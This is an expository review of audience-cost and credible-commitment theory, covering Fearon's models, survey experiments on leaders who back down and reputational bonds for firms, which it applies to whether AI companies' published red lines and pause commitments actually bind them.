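# Audience costs and public pledges: when a public commitment binds the one who makes it

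## What makes a public statement a commitment

An audience cost is the penalty that an audience imposes on someone who breaks a public commitment, in addition to any penalty for the outcome itself. The idea comes from the study of international crises. Fearon (1994) used it in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* to explain how rival governments can learn from each other's public threats. It is now relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), many of which have published red lines, meaning limits they say they will not cross.

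A company might announce that it will not release a new AI model until certain safeguards are ready, such as protection against theft of the model and filters that stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The company gives up almost nothing by promising this, because the model does not exist yet. A year later the model is ready but the safeguards are not, a competitor is about to release something similar, and customers are waiting. The company now has reasons to release the model that it did not have when it made the promise, and the announcement does nothing to stop it.

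Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and a credible commitment as one that the other side believes the speaker will uphold. Game theorists also require that upholding the pledge be the rational choice at the moment of decision, whatever seemed rational when the speaker made it. Patell and Guest describe two ways a pledge can fail that test, both of which can happen to a company between announcement and release. The gains from breaking the pledge may grow until they far outweigh a penalty that once looked large, or the speaker may change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things.

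The surest remedy is to remove the option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A company could, for instance, never build the dangerous ability into its model. They think such guarantees are hard to achieve and even harder for outsiders to verify. A public statement is weaker because it leaves the option open and, at best, gives the speaker more to lose by taking it.

### Three prices for retreat

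Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses the sale of a house to show how a penalty for backing down changes a choice. A buyer values the house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, since both know he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $18,000 would then leave him $3,000 worse off than walking away, so his claim would be true, and the seller could either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

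Nobody holds a formal bet against the AI company. Its announcement can still put something at stake, and there are three main candidates.

One way a public statement becomes a commitment is through an audience cost, the punishment a company may face for going back on its word. Legislators may call hearings, employees may resign, and journalists or the public may campaign against it.

A public statement can also commit a firm through a reputational bond, which is the future business, trust or goodwill the firm stands to lose if it breaks its word. Customers don't have to be angry for this loss to occur. A hospital that buys from the firm may simply decide that its promises about patient data are less reliable than it had thought, and sign with another supplier. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points to a parallel in the economist Michael Spence's 1970s work on "contingent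 contracts", under which a seller's reward depends on what the buyer later finds out about the product.

The last is consistency pressure, the inner pull to act in line with what one has said, whether or not anyone punishes inconsistency. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) trace the idea to Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), which describes how people strive for internal consistency, and report that campaigns to save energy or raise donations have used it with much success. Whether it can bind a company is less clear. A company has no self-concept, so the pressure would have to work through the executives who made the promise, and would end when they left.

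All three are ways of tying hands, which means that the speaker suffers a loss only by retreating later. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs, which means spending resources now, whatever one does later, to show that one is serious. If the company spends $100 million on security before it has a model to protect, the money is gone whether it keeps its promise or not. Outsiders may still treat the spending as evidence of sincerity, since a company with no intention of waiting would not have bothered. But that inference holds only if a sincere company is willing to spend more than an insincere one. Patell and Guest argue that among states close to overwhelming power, the aggressive state is willing to spend more to look restrained, because it gains most from being trusted.

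The two mechanisms overlap in practice. Slantchev, a political scientist, argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. Security spending is similar, since it gets the safeguards ready sooner and so makes the promise easier to keep. Quek adds two further mechanisms. Installment costs, like the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later whatever the speaker does. Reducible costs come up front, but the speaker can recover some of them by keeping its word, as with a deposit that the company would get back only if it waited for the safeguards. In Quek's experiments, tied-hands signals were more credible than a signal with no cost only when their cost was high, but reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low.

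In October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI. It classed public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, and investment in testing facilities as sunk costs. This classification identifies the type of signal but doesn't show how much those who make a commitment would lose by backing out.

### The broken word and the bad outcome

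Suppose the company releases its model early and a criminal uses it to do serious harm. The public will be furious, but much of that anger would have arisen even if the company had never promised anything. The audience cost is only the extra anger caused by the broken promise. To isolate it, one would have to compare two companies that made the same release with the same consequences, only one of which had promised to wait.

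Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) surveyed 2,226 people in the United States for *Backing Out or Backing In*. Respondents read about a president who responds to one country's invasion of another. The president's approval was 51 per cent when he or she had said the United States would stay out and it did, but 29 per cent when the president had threatened to send troops and then sent none. American forces stayed at home in both versions, so the empty threat lowered approval by 22 percentage points.

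The survey also tested the reverse case, in which the president promised to stay out and then intervened. Approval was 41 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when the president had threatened to intervene and did so. This 12-point penalty was a little over half as large as in the first comparison.

This second comparison matters more for AI because red lines on AI safety are mostly promises of restraint ("I will not do this") rather than threats ("I will act if you do"). Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, observes that scholars of international relations have concentrated on threats. The evidence on restraint is also less reliable. When Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the survey in the summer of 2021, they again found a penalty for the abandoned threat but none for the broken promise to stay out.

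Levy and colleagues suggest that a promise of restraint may bind less than a threat because a threat spells out what would trigger it, which makes a failure to act easy to spot, while people who hear "we will stay out" may silently add "at this time". The target of a threat also finds out at once whether it was empty, whereas an AI company decides whether to keep its promise in an internal meeting. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances of restraint less so. If the same is true of companies, the developer furthest ahead will have the most trouble convincing anyone that it will hold back.

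### Where AI companies write their red lines down

Most of these promises are in a safety framework, an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The level of capability that triggers the response is called a capability threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, the company will add stated security measures and monitoring. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

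The stated responses vary considerably. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, Meta would withhold a model that reached its "high" threshold and stop development at "critical". OpenAI would halt further development at its own "critical" level until safeguards met a matching standard. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's, first made in 2023, has the longest history. Amazon's framework was closest to the example used here. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, Amazon would not publicly deploy a model over its threshold without "appropriate" safeguards, so much depends on who decides what is appropriate.

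### What must happen before anyone pays

A company faces a penalty for retreating from a public pledge only if somebody notices the retreat, judges it a breach, cares about it, and can do something about it.

The first requirement is that others can notice whether the promise was kept. Schelling pointed out that one can pledge a reputation only if both the original position and the final outcome become known. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, but it is harder to tell whether the model's safeguards met the promised standard. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, little public information on which to base such assessments, and no standardised external audits.

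The audience also has to agree that the promise covered what the company did. Levy and colleagues open with the example of Abraham Lincoln, who had promised not to invade the American South and then wrote in April 1861 that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". Schelling called this kind of reinterpretation casuistry, and advised anyone about to concede to find a reading of the original commitment that even the adversary would accept. He also thought firm commitments usually need a principle behind them. A union that insists on a wage of $2.07½ has no obvious reason to refuse $2.02¼, but one that insists on pay keeping up with the cost of living can justify its demand. A capability threshold has the same weakness as the $2.07½ demand if there is no evident reason for where it is set.

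An audience may notice a broken commitment and not mind. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Takei found something similar among 1,515 Americans who read about a future military build-up by China or Japan. Reminding them that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint cut the share who would believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China, a rival. For Japan, an ally, the fall was 5 points and not statistically significant. The AI company's pledge has a similar weakness, because the customers best placed to punish an early release are often the ones who wanted the model. Schelling saw the same flaw in his house buyer's bet, because the seller can pay the third party to call it off.

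Last, the audience needs some way to punish a broken pledge. A customer with no other supplier has none, and a large public that disapproves but cannot coordinate has very little. Patell and Guest make this point about states, arguing that a country that gained a decisive advantage through AI might stop caring how other countries treated it.

A hypothetical example shows how much these conditions can reduce the expected penalty. Suppose early release is worth $50 million to the company, and a full public reaction would cost it $200 million. If that reaction were certain, the company would do better to keep its promise. But suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that anyone notices the breach and, at each later step, an even chance that the audience calls it a breach, minds, and can act. The chance of a full reaction is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in ten. The expected penalty is only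 $20 million, which is less than the gain from early release, so the company releases the model.

A company that wants to retreat can also choose how to do it. It can breach the promise openly, by releasing the model without the safeguards while the promise still stands. This is the easiest form to recognise and probably the rarest. It can instead revise the policy and comply with the new version. Revision is hard to judge, because a company that learns its threshold was badly drawn ought to redraw it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted for that reason or for convenience. The company can also keep the wording but redefine the threshold, deciding that this model falls just short of it or that a lesser safeguard counts. Both revision and redefinition make it harder to call the retreat a breach. Finally, the company can silently drop the promise from the next edition of the document,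 which makes the retreat harder to notice.

*Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) shows experimentally that a state can reduce the audience costs its opponent would face for backing down, for instance by offering reassurance or reframing the retreat in terms of shared norms. A government that wanted the AI company's model could do much the same by praising the early release as a public service.

### Kinds of evidence

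Researchers cannot observe the whole sequence from promise to punishment with any single method. Formal models can show when a penalty for retreat would make a statement believable, given assumptions about what each side wants and knows, but they cannot show that anyone is actually punished. Historical records show what leaders said and did under real pressure, but they suffer from the selection problem. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) notes that leaders are less likely to make an empty threat when they expect a higher penalty for it, so historians seldom see the retreats that would be punished most. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning the retreat at random, but they measure opinions about an imaginary leader.

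Experiments can detect consistency pressure by comparing people who made a pledge with people who did not, but they study individuals, not organisations. Studies of firms can estimate the monetary value of the reputational bond in cases where customers or investors learned of the breach. The record of the AI companies is the most directly relevant to red lines, but it is short, covers only a handful of firms, and includes no comparable company that made the same decision without having promised anything.

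## Formal models of when a public statement binds

Schelling thought it a paradox of bargaining that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house buyer binds himself with a bet whose size both sides know. A political leader who makes a public threat has no such bet, so other governments can only guess how much the leader would suffer for backing down and how much he or she would mind a war. Game theorists have asked what a public statement can still achieve under those conditions, first for disputes between states and then for firms.

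### A threat in numbers

Suppose one state, the challenger, publicly threatens war unless another, the defender, hands over a province. If the defender refuses, the challenger must fight or back down. The challenger expects a net loss of 20 from fighting (all the numbers here are invented) and a loss of *a*, the audience cost, from backing down. If *a* is 10, it backs down, because that is the smaller loss. If *a* is 30, it fights. The higher audience cost changes the challenger's choice by making backing down worse, while the expected loss from war stays the same.

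The defender loses 100 if it concedes. If it resists, it loses 130 if the challenger fights and nothing if the challenger backs down. Its expected loss from resisting is therefore 130 times the chance of a fight, which exceeds 100 once that chance is above about 77 per cent. The defender resists if it knows *a* is 10. If it knows *a* is 30, it is certain the challenger will fight, so it concedes, and the challenger gets the province without a war or an audience cost.

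Usually the defender knows neither *a* nor how much the challenger dislikes war. Suppose that of 100 leaders who might make this threat, 60 would carry it out and 40 would be bluffing. The chance of a fight if the defender resists is 60 per cent, and the defender takes that risk. If the prospect of public humiliation deters 25 of the bluffers, 60 of the 75 leaders who still make the threat mean it. The chance of a fight is then 80 per cent, and the defender concedes. An audience cost can therefore make a threat believable without changing any leader's willingness to fight, because it deters some bluffers from making the threat.

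### Fearon's standoff

Fearon modeled these effects in a crisis that unfolds over time, which he called a political "war of attrition". Özyurt's *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (2014) describes the model. Two states want the same prize. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which here means letting the public confrontation continue. If either attacks, both suffer the losses of a war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the side that backed down incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the crisis began. Each leader knows how damaging war would be for their own side but not for the other.

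Suppose first that two states in a dispute know each other's costs. War would cost each side 20, and the audience cost of backing down grows by 4 a week for state A and by 2 a week for state B. After five weeks A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on it will not back down. B reaches that point only after ten weeks. B can foresee that at week five it will have to either give way, at a cost of 10, or face an attack. It therefore gives way on the first day, when doing so costs nothing. A wins the prize without escalation, only because its audience cost would have grown faster.

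When neither side knows the other's cost of war, the standoff can last because each has some reason to hope the other will back down. Waiting another week raises a leader's audience cost, but it also gives the opponent another week to back down. Leaders with high costs of war back down along the way, so those who remain are increasingly likely to be willing to fight. Eventually the crisis reaches a horizon, after which no remaining leader prefers backing down to war.

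A numerical example shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each side, and each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A's audience costs again grow by 4 a week and B's by 2. The horizon is then five weeks, when A's audience cost has reached 20 and B's has reached 10. Half of A's leaders hold out to the end, those for whom war would cost less than 20. For B the cut-off is 10, so only a quarter hold out. B gives way in about 64 per cent of these crises (25 per cent on the first day) and A in about 23 per cent. In the remaining one in eight, both hold out and war follows.

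The two states in this example differ only in how fast their audience costs grow. Fearon's central result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, while the military strength and interests that everyone could observe beforehand have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. He suggested that democracies have stronger audiences and so can signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships. Slantchev, in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, stresses that this last step is a separate assumption, since the model itself does not connect audience costs to a type of government.

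Özyurt shows that the central result can also reverse. In Fearon's model, a leader holds out only because the humiliation of retreat would be worse than war. Özyurt adds leaders who would never back down for other reasons, such as a belief that nobody at home would ratify a concession. An ordinary leader can then gain by pretending to be stubborn. This is easier for the state whose audience cost grows slowly, because its ordinary leaders quit at a faster rate, so one who is still holding out after several weeks seems more likely to be stubborn. If *z* is the chance that a leader is stubborn, the state with the faster-growing cost has the advantage only while the value of the prize, divided by the cost of war, exceeds *z*/(1 − *z*). With a prize worth 10 and a war that costs 20, the other state has the advantage once *z* is above one third. A high initial audience cost always helps in this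 model.

Slantchev lists five premises behind Fearon's conclusion. Backing down must hurt more than losing the prize alone, the extra cost must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to grow until war looks preferable. The challenger must also have no other way of coercing its opponent, and its threat must not make it harder for the opponent to concede. Slantchev doubts that leaders can create costs large enough to make war the better choice. If they can't, *a* in the province example would never exceed 20, and a defender who knew that the challenger disliked war could safely refuse to concede.

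### The danger of being locked in

Tying hands does the challenger little harm if the threat works but much more if it fails. If *a* is 30 and the defender resists anyway, perhaps because it did not believe the threat, the challenger fights a war with a payoff of −20. It could have avoided that loss by saying nothing.

The defender may have an audience too. Suppose its government announces that it will never give up the province, which adds 40 to its cost of conceding. It now loses 140 by conceding and at most 130 by resisting, so it will resist even if it is certain of war. The challenger, with *a* at 30, will fight. Both governments have made themselves fully credible, and they end up in a war that neither wanted. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, comments that the remedy for a government's inability to show that it is serious can be worse than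 the inability itself. This danger gives leaders a reason to threaten in private. A private threat may win smaller concessions, but the opponent can make them without having to justify them to a wider public.

Sinking costs does not lock the challenger into fighting. If it spends 15 on a naval exercise instead of making a public threat, the 15 is gone whether it later fights or retreats, so retreat is still better than war by the same 20 points. But the exercise can only show that the challenger was already serious, not make it serious. The challenger also loses the 15 even when the exercise succeeds. If it values the province at 50, it is left with 35 after winning this way, compared with the full 50 if it wins by tying its hands.

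In his 1997 model, Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, despite the greater risk of war, and that they never bluff with either kind of signal. The finding about bluffing may depend on treating the two kinds separately. Mobilising an army combines them, because the money spent improves the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive later. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled a signal with both effects and found that bluffing was possible.

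### Why an audience would punish

The model has so far assumed the audience cost, but it is much harder to explain why citizens would impose it. Once the defender has refused to hand over the province, the challenger's citizens stand to lose 20 in a war and nothing in a quiet retreat, so they ought to be relieved if their leader retreats. Punishing the leader for retreating looks irrational, and if everyone can foresee that the citizens will forgive it, *a* is zero and the threat was worthless from the start. For the audience cost to make the leader's threat believable, the citizens' threat to punish a retreat must itself be believable.

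Fearon argued that citizens would punish a leader for failing to uphold national honour. He added that if citizens could write a contract for their leader, they would want it to penalise backing down after an escalation, because the penalty would strengthen the leader's bargaining position abroad. Slantchev replies that wanting such a commitment does not make it believable. If it did, leaders could promise to resign after a failed bluff and would not need an audience. A shared sense of honour does not give citizens a reason to punish either, since a leader who values honour exactly as they do will bluff only when they would have. They might have a reason if they minded the retreat more than the leader did, but Slantchev thinks this is rare, because public opinion in a crisis more often opposes escalation than demands it. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) considers two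 further objections that survey experiments can test. Citizens may judge only the outcome, or they may even give a leader credit for trying before conceding.

A more promising answer is that voters learn something from the retreat. In *International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998), voters cannot observe how able their leader is, but abler leaders get better results in a crisis. Only a leader who expects to do badly would back out of a threat, so a retreat suggests incompetence and gives voters a selfish reason to choose somebody else. They have this reason even if they think the retreat was right, as it may well have been for a weak leader.

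Slantchev points out a gap in this argument. In the equilibrium of Smith's model, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone, weak leaders foresee what a retreat would reveal and never make threats. Nobody therefore backs down from a threat, and voters cannot learn from experience what a broken one means. Smith has to assume that voters would take it as a sign of the least competent kind of leader. The theory thus has the same selection problem that troubles historians.

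In Slantchev's account, citizens forgive honest mistakes but want to punish a leader who did something they would not have wanted had they known what the leader knew. They therefore need information about the quality of the policy, but the people best placed to supply it have reasons to mislead them. Governments defend their own decisions. The opposition is too frightened to speak up in a dictatorship and may say anything that wins votes in a democracy, so citizens learn little from it in either. If politicians are the only source of information, audience costs can arise only in mixed regimes, under fairly restrictive conditions. With a free press, they can also arise in democracies, even if the press is unreliable and biased, provided that politicians cannot easily manipulate it.

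This partly answers the objection about sensible retreats. An informed audience would excuse a leader who backed down because circumstances had changed, and would punish only one who made a reckless threat or dropped a sound one for private advantage. The penalty therefore also depends on how well outsiders can tell these cases apart, and a public that cannot may excuse all of them.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, ask what penalties citizens should set for leaders. They argue that the penalties should serve the policy outcomes citizens want, and so may not match what citizens think of each action. Voters who dislike war might still benefit from voting out leaders who back down, if the prospect of losing office keeps leaders from making empty threats. This works only if voters follow through, which they are more likely to do when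 the replacement would govern about as well, because they then lose little by removing the incumbent.

Slantchev knows of only one reason why the audience cost should grow as a crisis goes on, which is that leaders who campaign for a firm line change what the public wants. By the end, citizens oppose a retreat because they have come to believe in the cause, and they would be angry whether or not the leader had promised anything. Slantchev counts this as an audience cost too, using the term for more than the penalty for a broken promise. Citizens punish the leader for abandoning a policy they want, which makes retreat more damaging to the leader, just as punishment for a broken promise would.

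### When a firm keeps its word

It is easier to explain why customers stop buying from a firm that deceived them, since they lose nothing by avoiding a product they no longer trust.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a firm that promises high quality to customers who cannot check it before they buy. No court enforces the promise, and the managers care only about money. The firm can cheat by selling low-quality goods at the high price, but every customer then hears about it and never trusts its promises of quality again. The firm keeps its promise if the stream of profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

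What that stream is worth today depends on the discount rate, the rate at which the firm marks down money it will receive in the future. A profit of 10 a year that continues indefinitely is worth 10 divided by the discount rate. At 10 per cent that makes 100. If cheating would bring in 60, the firm keeps its word. At 25 per cent the same stream is worth only 40, and the firm cheats. The switch comes at about 17 per cent. (Klein and Leffler also discount the gain from cheating by one period, which moves the switch to 20 per cent and leaves both answers as they were.)

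Ordinary competition can therefore destroy the incentive to be honest. If rivals push the price down to the cost of production, the firm earns no extra profit and has nothing to lose by cheating, even though everyone would find out. Customers who want reliable quality have to pay a premium over cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". They credit Adam Smith with the same idea, citing his 1776 observation that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workmen because people entrusted them with precious metals.

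A price premium attracts new firms, but they cannot win customers by undercutting it, because customers would take a lower price as a sign that the firm means to cheat. Firms compete instead by spending on things that would be worth little if they lost their reputation, such as a distinctive sign, an advertising campaign or an expensive carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. The money is a sunk cost, but customers can infer something about the reputational bond from it, since a firm is unlikely to spend so much unless it expects to stay in business and earn it back.

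The model shows how large the lost profits would have to be to keep a firm honest, but only measurement can show whether real firms lose that much. It also shows the effect of a race between competitors. Suppose the managers of the honest firm, which has a discount rate of 10 per cent, come to believe that there is a 15 per cent chance each year of a rival taking the whole market whatever they do. Because they may not be around to earn the future profits, they value those profits less, roughly as if their discount rate had risen by 15 points. The firm then cheats, like the one at 25 per cent, even though its managers are no greedier or less patient than before.

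A race can also raise the gain from cheating, if whoever is first to market keeps most of the customers. If the gain were 120 instead of 60, the firm would cheat even at 10 per cent. Rapid growth reduces the incentive to cheat, and Klein and Leffler note that a firm which expects rising demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If the profit of 10 grew by 10 per cent a year, even the firm at 25 per cent would value it at about 67, more than the original gain of 60, and would keep its word. The AI industry combines fierce competition with very fast growth, so we can't tell from the model alone which effect is stronger there.

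If a firm and its customers both know when it will stop trading, no price premium is high enough to keep the firm honest. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality in that period, so the firm has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The premium can still work if nobody knows the date. An AI developer that expected one particular breakthrough to free it from needing customers would be close to having a known end date, at least if its customers expected the same.

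### What the models imply for promises about AI

The categories that *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, CSET, 2023) applies to AI commitments matter because the formal models predict different effects for each. A pledge to test AI models, which ties hands, can restrain a company that would otherwise skip the tests, but only if the penalty for skipping them is larger than the gain. A testing facility is a sunk cost, and it may show that the company was serious when it built it. It does little to prevent a later change of mind, unless the facility would lose its value if the company lost its reputation.

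Patell and Guest analyze all four types of signal for a harder problem, a state's promise of restraint. In their model, state A may one day gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. A is either restrained, with nothing to gain from crushing state B, or aggressive. A first promises restraint and would lose an amount *m* by breaking that promise. B does not know which kind of state A is, and must either start a preventive war or wait. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

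Here B cannot learn from the promise whether A is restrained, because an aggressive A would promise the same thing. Making the promise carries no immediate penalty and averts a war, and A can break it later. A threat is different because the other side can call a bluff while it still has the power to resist. The promise can therefore reassure B only if even an aggressive A would be better off keeping it, which requires the penalty *m* to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If crushing B is worth 1,000 to an aggressive A and the penalty from the public reaction is 50, B should ignore the promise. Patell and Guest find one exception. If an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty is large enough, it will refuse to make the promise, so B can learn something from hearing it.

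Sunk costs and installment costs do worse in the model because they leave A's final decision unchanged, and if they were high enough to discourage an aggressive state, they would discourage a restrained one too.

B must also consider that A's government may change. Suppose B would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 100 by being crushed. Even if B is sure that A's present government is restrained, it will wait only if it thinks there is at most a 10 per cent chance that a later, aggressive government will use the advantage. Few governments could offer that much assurance about their successors.

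Patell and Guest think the United States would lose something by breaking such a promise, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered as an admired country, and its leaders might care about the difference. But they judge that this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible on its own. Their judgement is about gains on the scale of world domination. A company that releases a model too early normally gains much less, and it still needs customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators afterwards. An audience cost that would be trivial to a dominant state could therefore be enough to hold a company to its pledge, unless its leaders believe that winning the race would make them just as dominant.

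Even for states, the demands are lower when the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, or whether the United States would want to misuse the advantage. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to make preventive war look like a worse bet than holding off, and a modest penalty might provide that.

Patell and Guest see more potential in reducible costs, such as a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Such a deposit does not depend on voters getting angry on behalf of a foreign rival. But it would have to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and a sum that seems enormous today could seem small to a country that powerful AI had made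 far richer.

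## Survey experiments on leaders who back down

Researchers use survey experiments to try to measure the audience cost that theorists assume in formal models. In the standard design, all respondents read about the same crisis with the same ending, but they are randomly assigned to read that the leader either stayed out from the start or threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The audience cost is the difference in the leader's approval between the two groups.

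### Tomz's empty threat

In 2004 Tomz put such a crisis to a representative sample of 1,127 American adults, and he published the results in 2007 as *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. In the story, a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. The survey randomly varied the attacker's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the American economy, so that no single detail could drive the result. Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out and the invasion succeeded, while the other half read that the president made a threat and did not carry it out, and that the invasion succeeded.

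Among respondents who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33 per cent of those who read about a president who stayed out. The difference was 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval 10 to 22). So about two thirds of the disapproval of the bluffing president would probably have existed without the bluff.

In other versions, the president displayed force or used it on a limited scale before backing down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation, as Fearon's model requires. But a president who has sent forces has also taken risks for nothing, and some of the extra disapproval may be for that rather than for breaking his word.

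The 2007 article found the penalty throughout the population, and especially among politically active citizens, whom a leader has most reason to fear. In Levy and colleagues' summary of the reasons its respondents gave for disapproving, 72 per cent objected that the president had said one thing and done another, or 61 per cent excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most were worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and a minority mentioned honesty as a value in itself. The objection to dishonesty could apply just as easily to a company, though the worry about the country's reputation abroad probably could not.

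### Broken word or unwelcome threat

A president who threatens war and then backs down has both made a threat and broken a public commitment. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that some people punish the threat itself, and call this a belligerence cost. To separate it from the cost of inconsistency, they added a president who makes the threat and carries it out. If that president is also less popular than one who stays out, inconsistency cannot be the reason. Their results suggested that the usual comparison, between a president who backs down and one who stays out, overstates how much people care about inconsistency. The political scientist William Nomikos, writing for Duck of Minerva, cites their work as showing that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do.

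Trade policy shows how much the cost of making a threat can differ from the cost of backing down. In *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment on tariffs, respondents read about a president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. The president left things as they were, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. Americans rated the president lower for making the threat but generally supported backing down from it, so people may welcome a retreat from a commitment they never liked.

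In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019), Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis question whether earlier surveys isolated a concern for national reputation. The usual survey scenario does not explain why the leader stayed out or backed down, so respondents have to guess, and they may guess differently in the two cases. Respondents who seem to be punishing inconsistency may instead be judging the leader incompetent. In one of the experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. Information about the crisis also changed the measured penalty. When respondents believed that an intervention was likely to succeed, they thought less of a president who stayed out, and the gap between that president and one who threatened to intervene but backed down narrowed.

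The same study included a placebo test in which the leader who backed down was foreign. The theory predicts no audience cost in this case, because Americans have no reason to defend another country's honour, but one appeared anyway. Nomikos takes this as evidence that respondents simply dislike inconsistent politicians, wherever they come from. This counts against a theory based on national reputation, but it offers some hope that public pledges can bind a company, since people who dislike inconsistency in a foreign president might dislike it in a chief executive too.

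### When a promise of restraint breaks

In these experiments, the closest match to an AI company that breaks a promise of restraint is a president who promises to stay out of a war and later sends troops. Levy and colleagues call this "backing in". The penalty for it was 12 points, compared with 22 for "backing out" of a threat. Each group had between 365 and 378 respondents.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval when the president cited new information |
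|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent none | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |

Levy and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller penalty, both about how people understand the promise. The belligerence cost may be a third. Suppose breaking one's word lowers a president's approval by *c* points, making a threat lowers it by *b* points, and the two effects add up. The president who backs out has done both and is compared with one who did neither, so *c* + *b* = 22. The president who backs in has broken a promise without threatening anyone and is compared with one who did make a threat, so *c* − *b* = 12. These equations give *c* = 17 and *b* = 5.

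On this reading, Americans minded the two broken commitments equally. Breaking a promise of restraint appears to lose a president less approval only because the survey compared him with a president who had lost some approval by threatening war. The assumption that the penalties can be added together may be wrong, but the calculation shows how much the measured penalty depends on the baseline. The baseline could also help explain why the 2021 repeat of the survey, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs*, found no penalty for backing in. If Americans had come to dislike threats as much as they disliked broken promises, *c* − *b* would be zero. The replication itself does not settle whether the effect depends on the period or context, or whether scholars have overstated the importance of inconsistency.

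The survey also didn't include a leader who promised nothing, which is the baseline that would matter most for a company. Even the president who stayed out had announced the decision, and Levy and colleagues accept that silence might produce a different response. If the calculation above is right, a president who intervened after saying nothing would have had about 58 per cent approval, and the penalty for the broken promise would be 17 points rather than 12.

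A leader deciding whether to retreat has already made a public commitment, so the choice is between keeping it and breaking it. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make this point about threats. They therefore measured the cost of backing down against every other option, including war, and found that it can be made large by comparison. In Levy and colleagues' survey, a president who had threatened to intervene would lose 24 points of approval by backing out instead of going in, while one who had promised to stay out would lose only 10 by going in. Approval alone thus gave the president less reason to keep a promise to stay out than to carry out a threat.

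The survey also asked whether other countries would believe the president's threats and promises in future. Backing out and backing in each raised the share who thought this unlikely by more than 30 points. Backing out also raised the share who thought the president incompetent by over 30 points, but backing in raised it by only 8. Respondents also saw little damage to the country's general reputation from backing in. So they could think the intervention reasonably competent and still conclude that other countries would be less likely to believe the president. Similarly, a company's customers might be content with an early release but ignore the next safety pledge.

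Takei's 2025 experiment on China and Japan supports the point about trust and isolates the effect of a broken commitment better than most, because the military build-up was the same whether or not respondents learned that it broke a commitment. In the previous study by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, China also behaved more aggressively when it broke its commitment, so respondents might have been reacting to the aggression. In Takei's experiment, belief in future commitments fell by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan on a four-point scale, and both drops on this measure were statistically significant.

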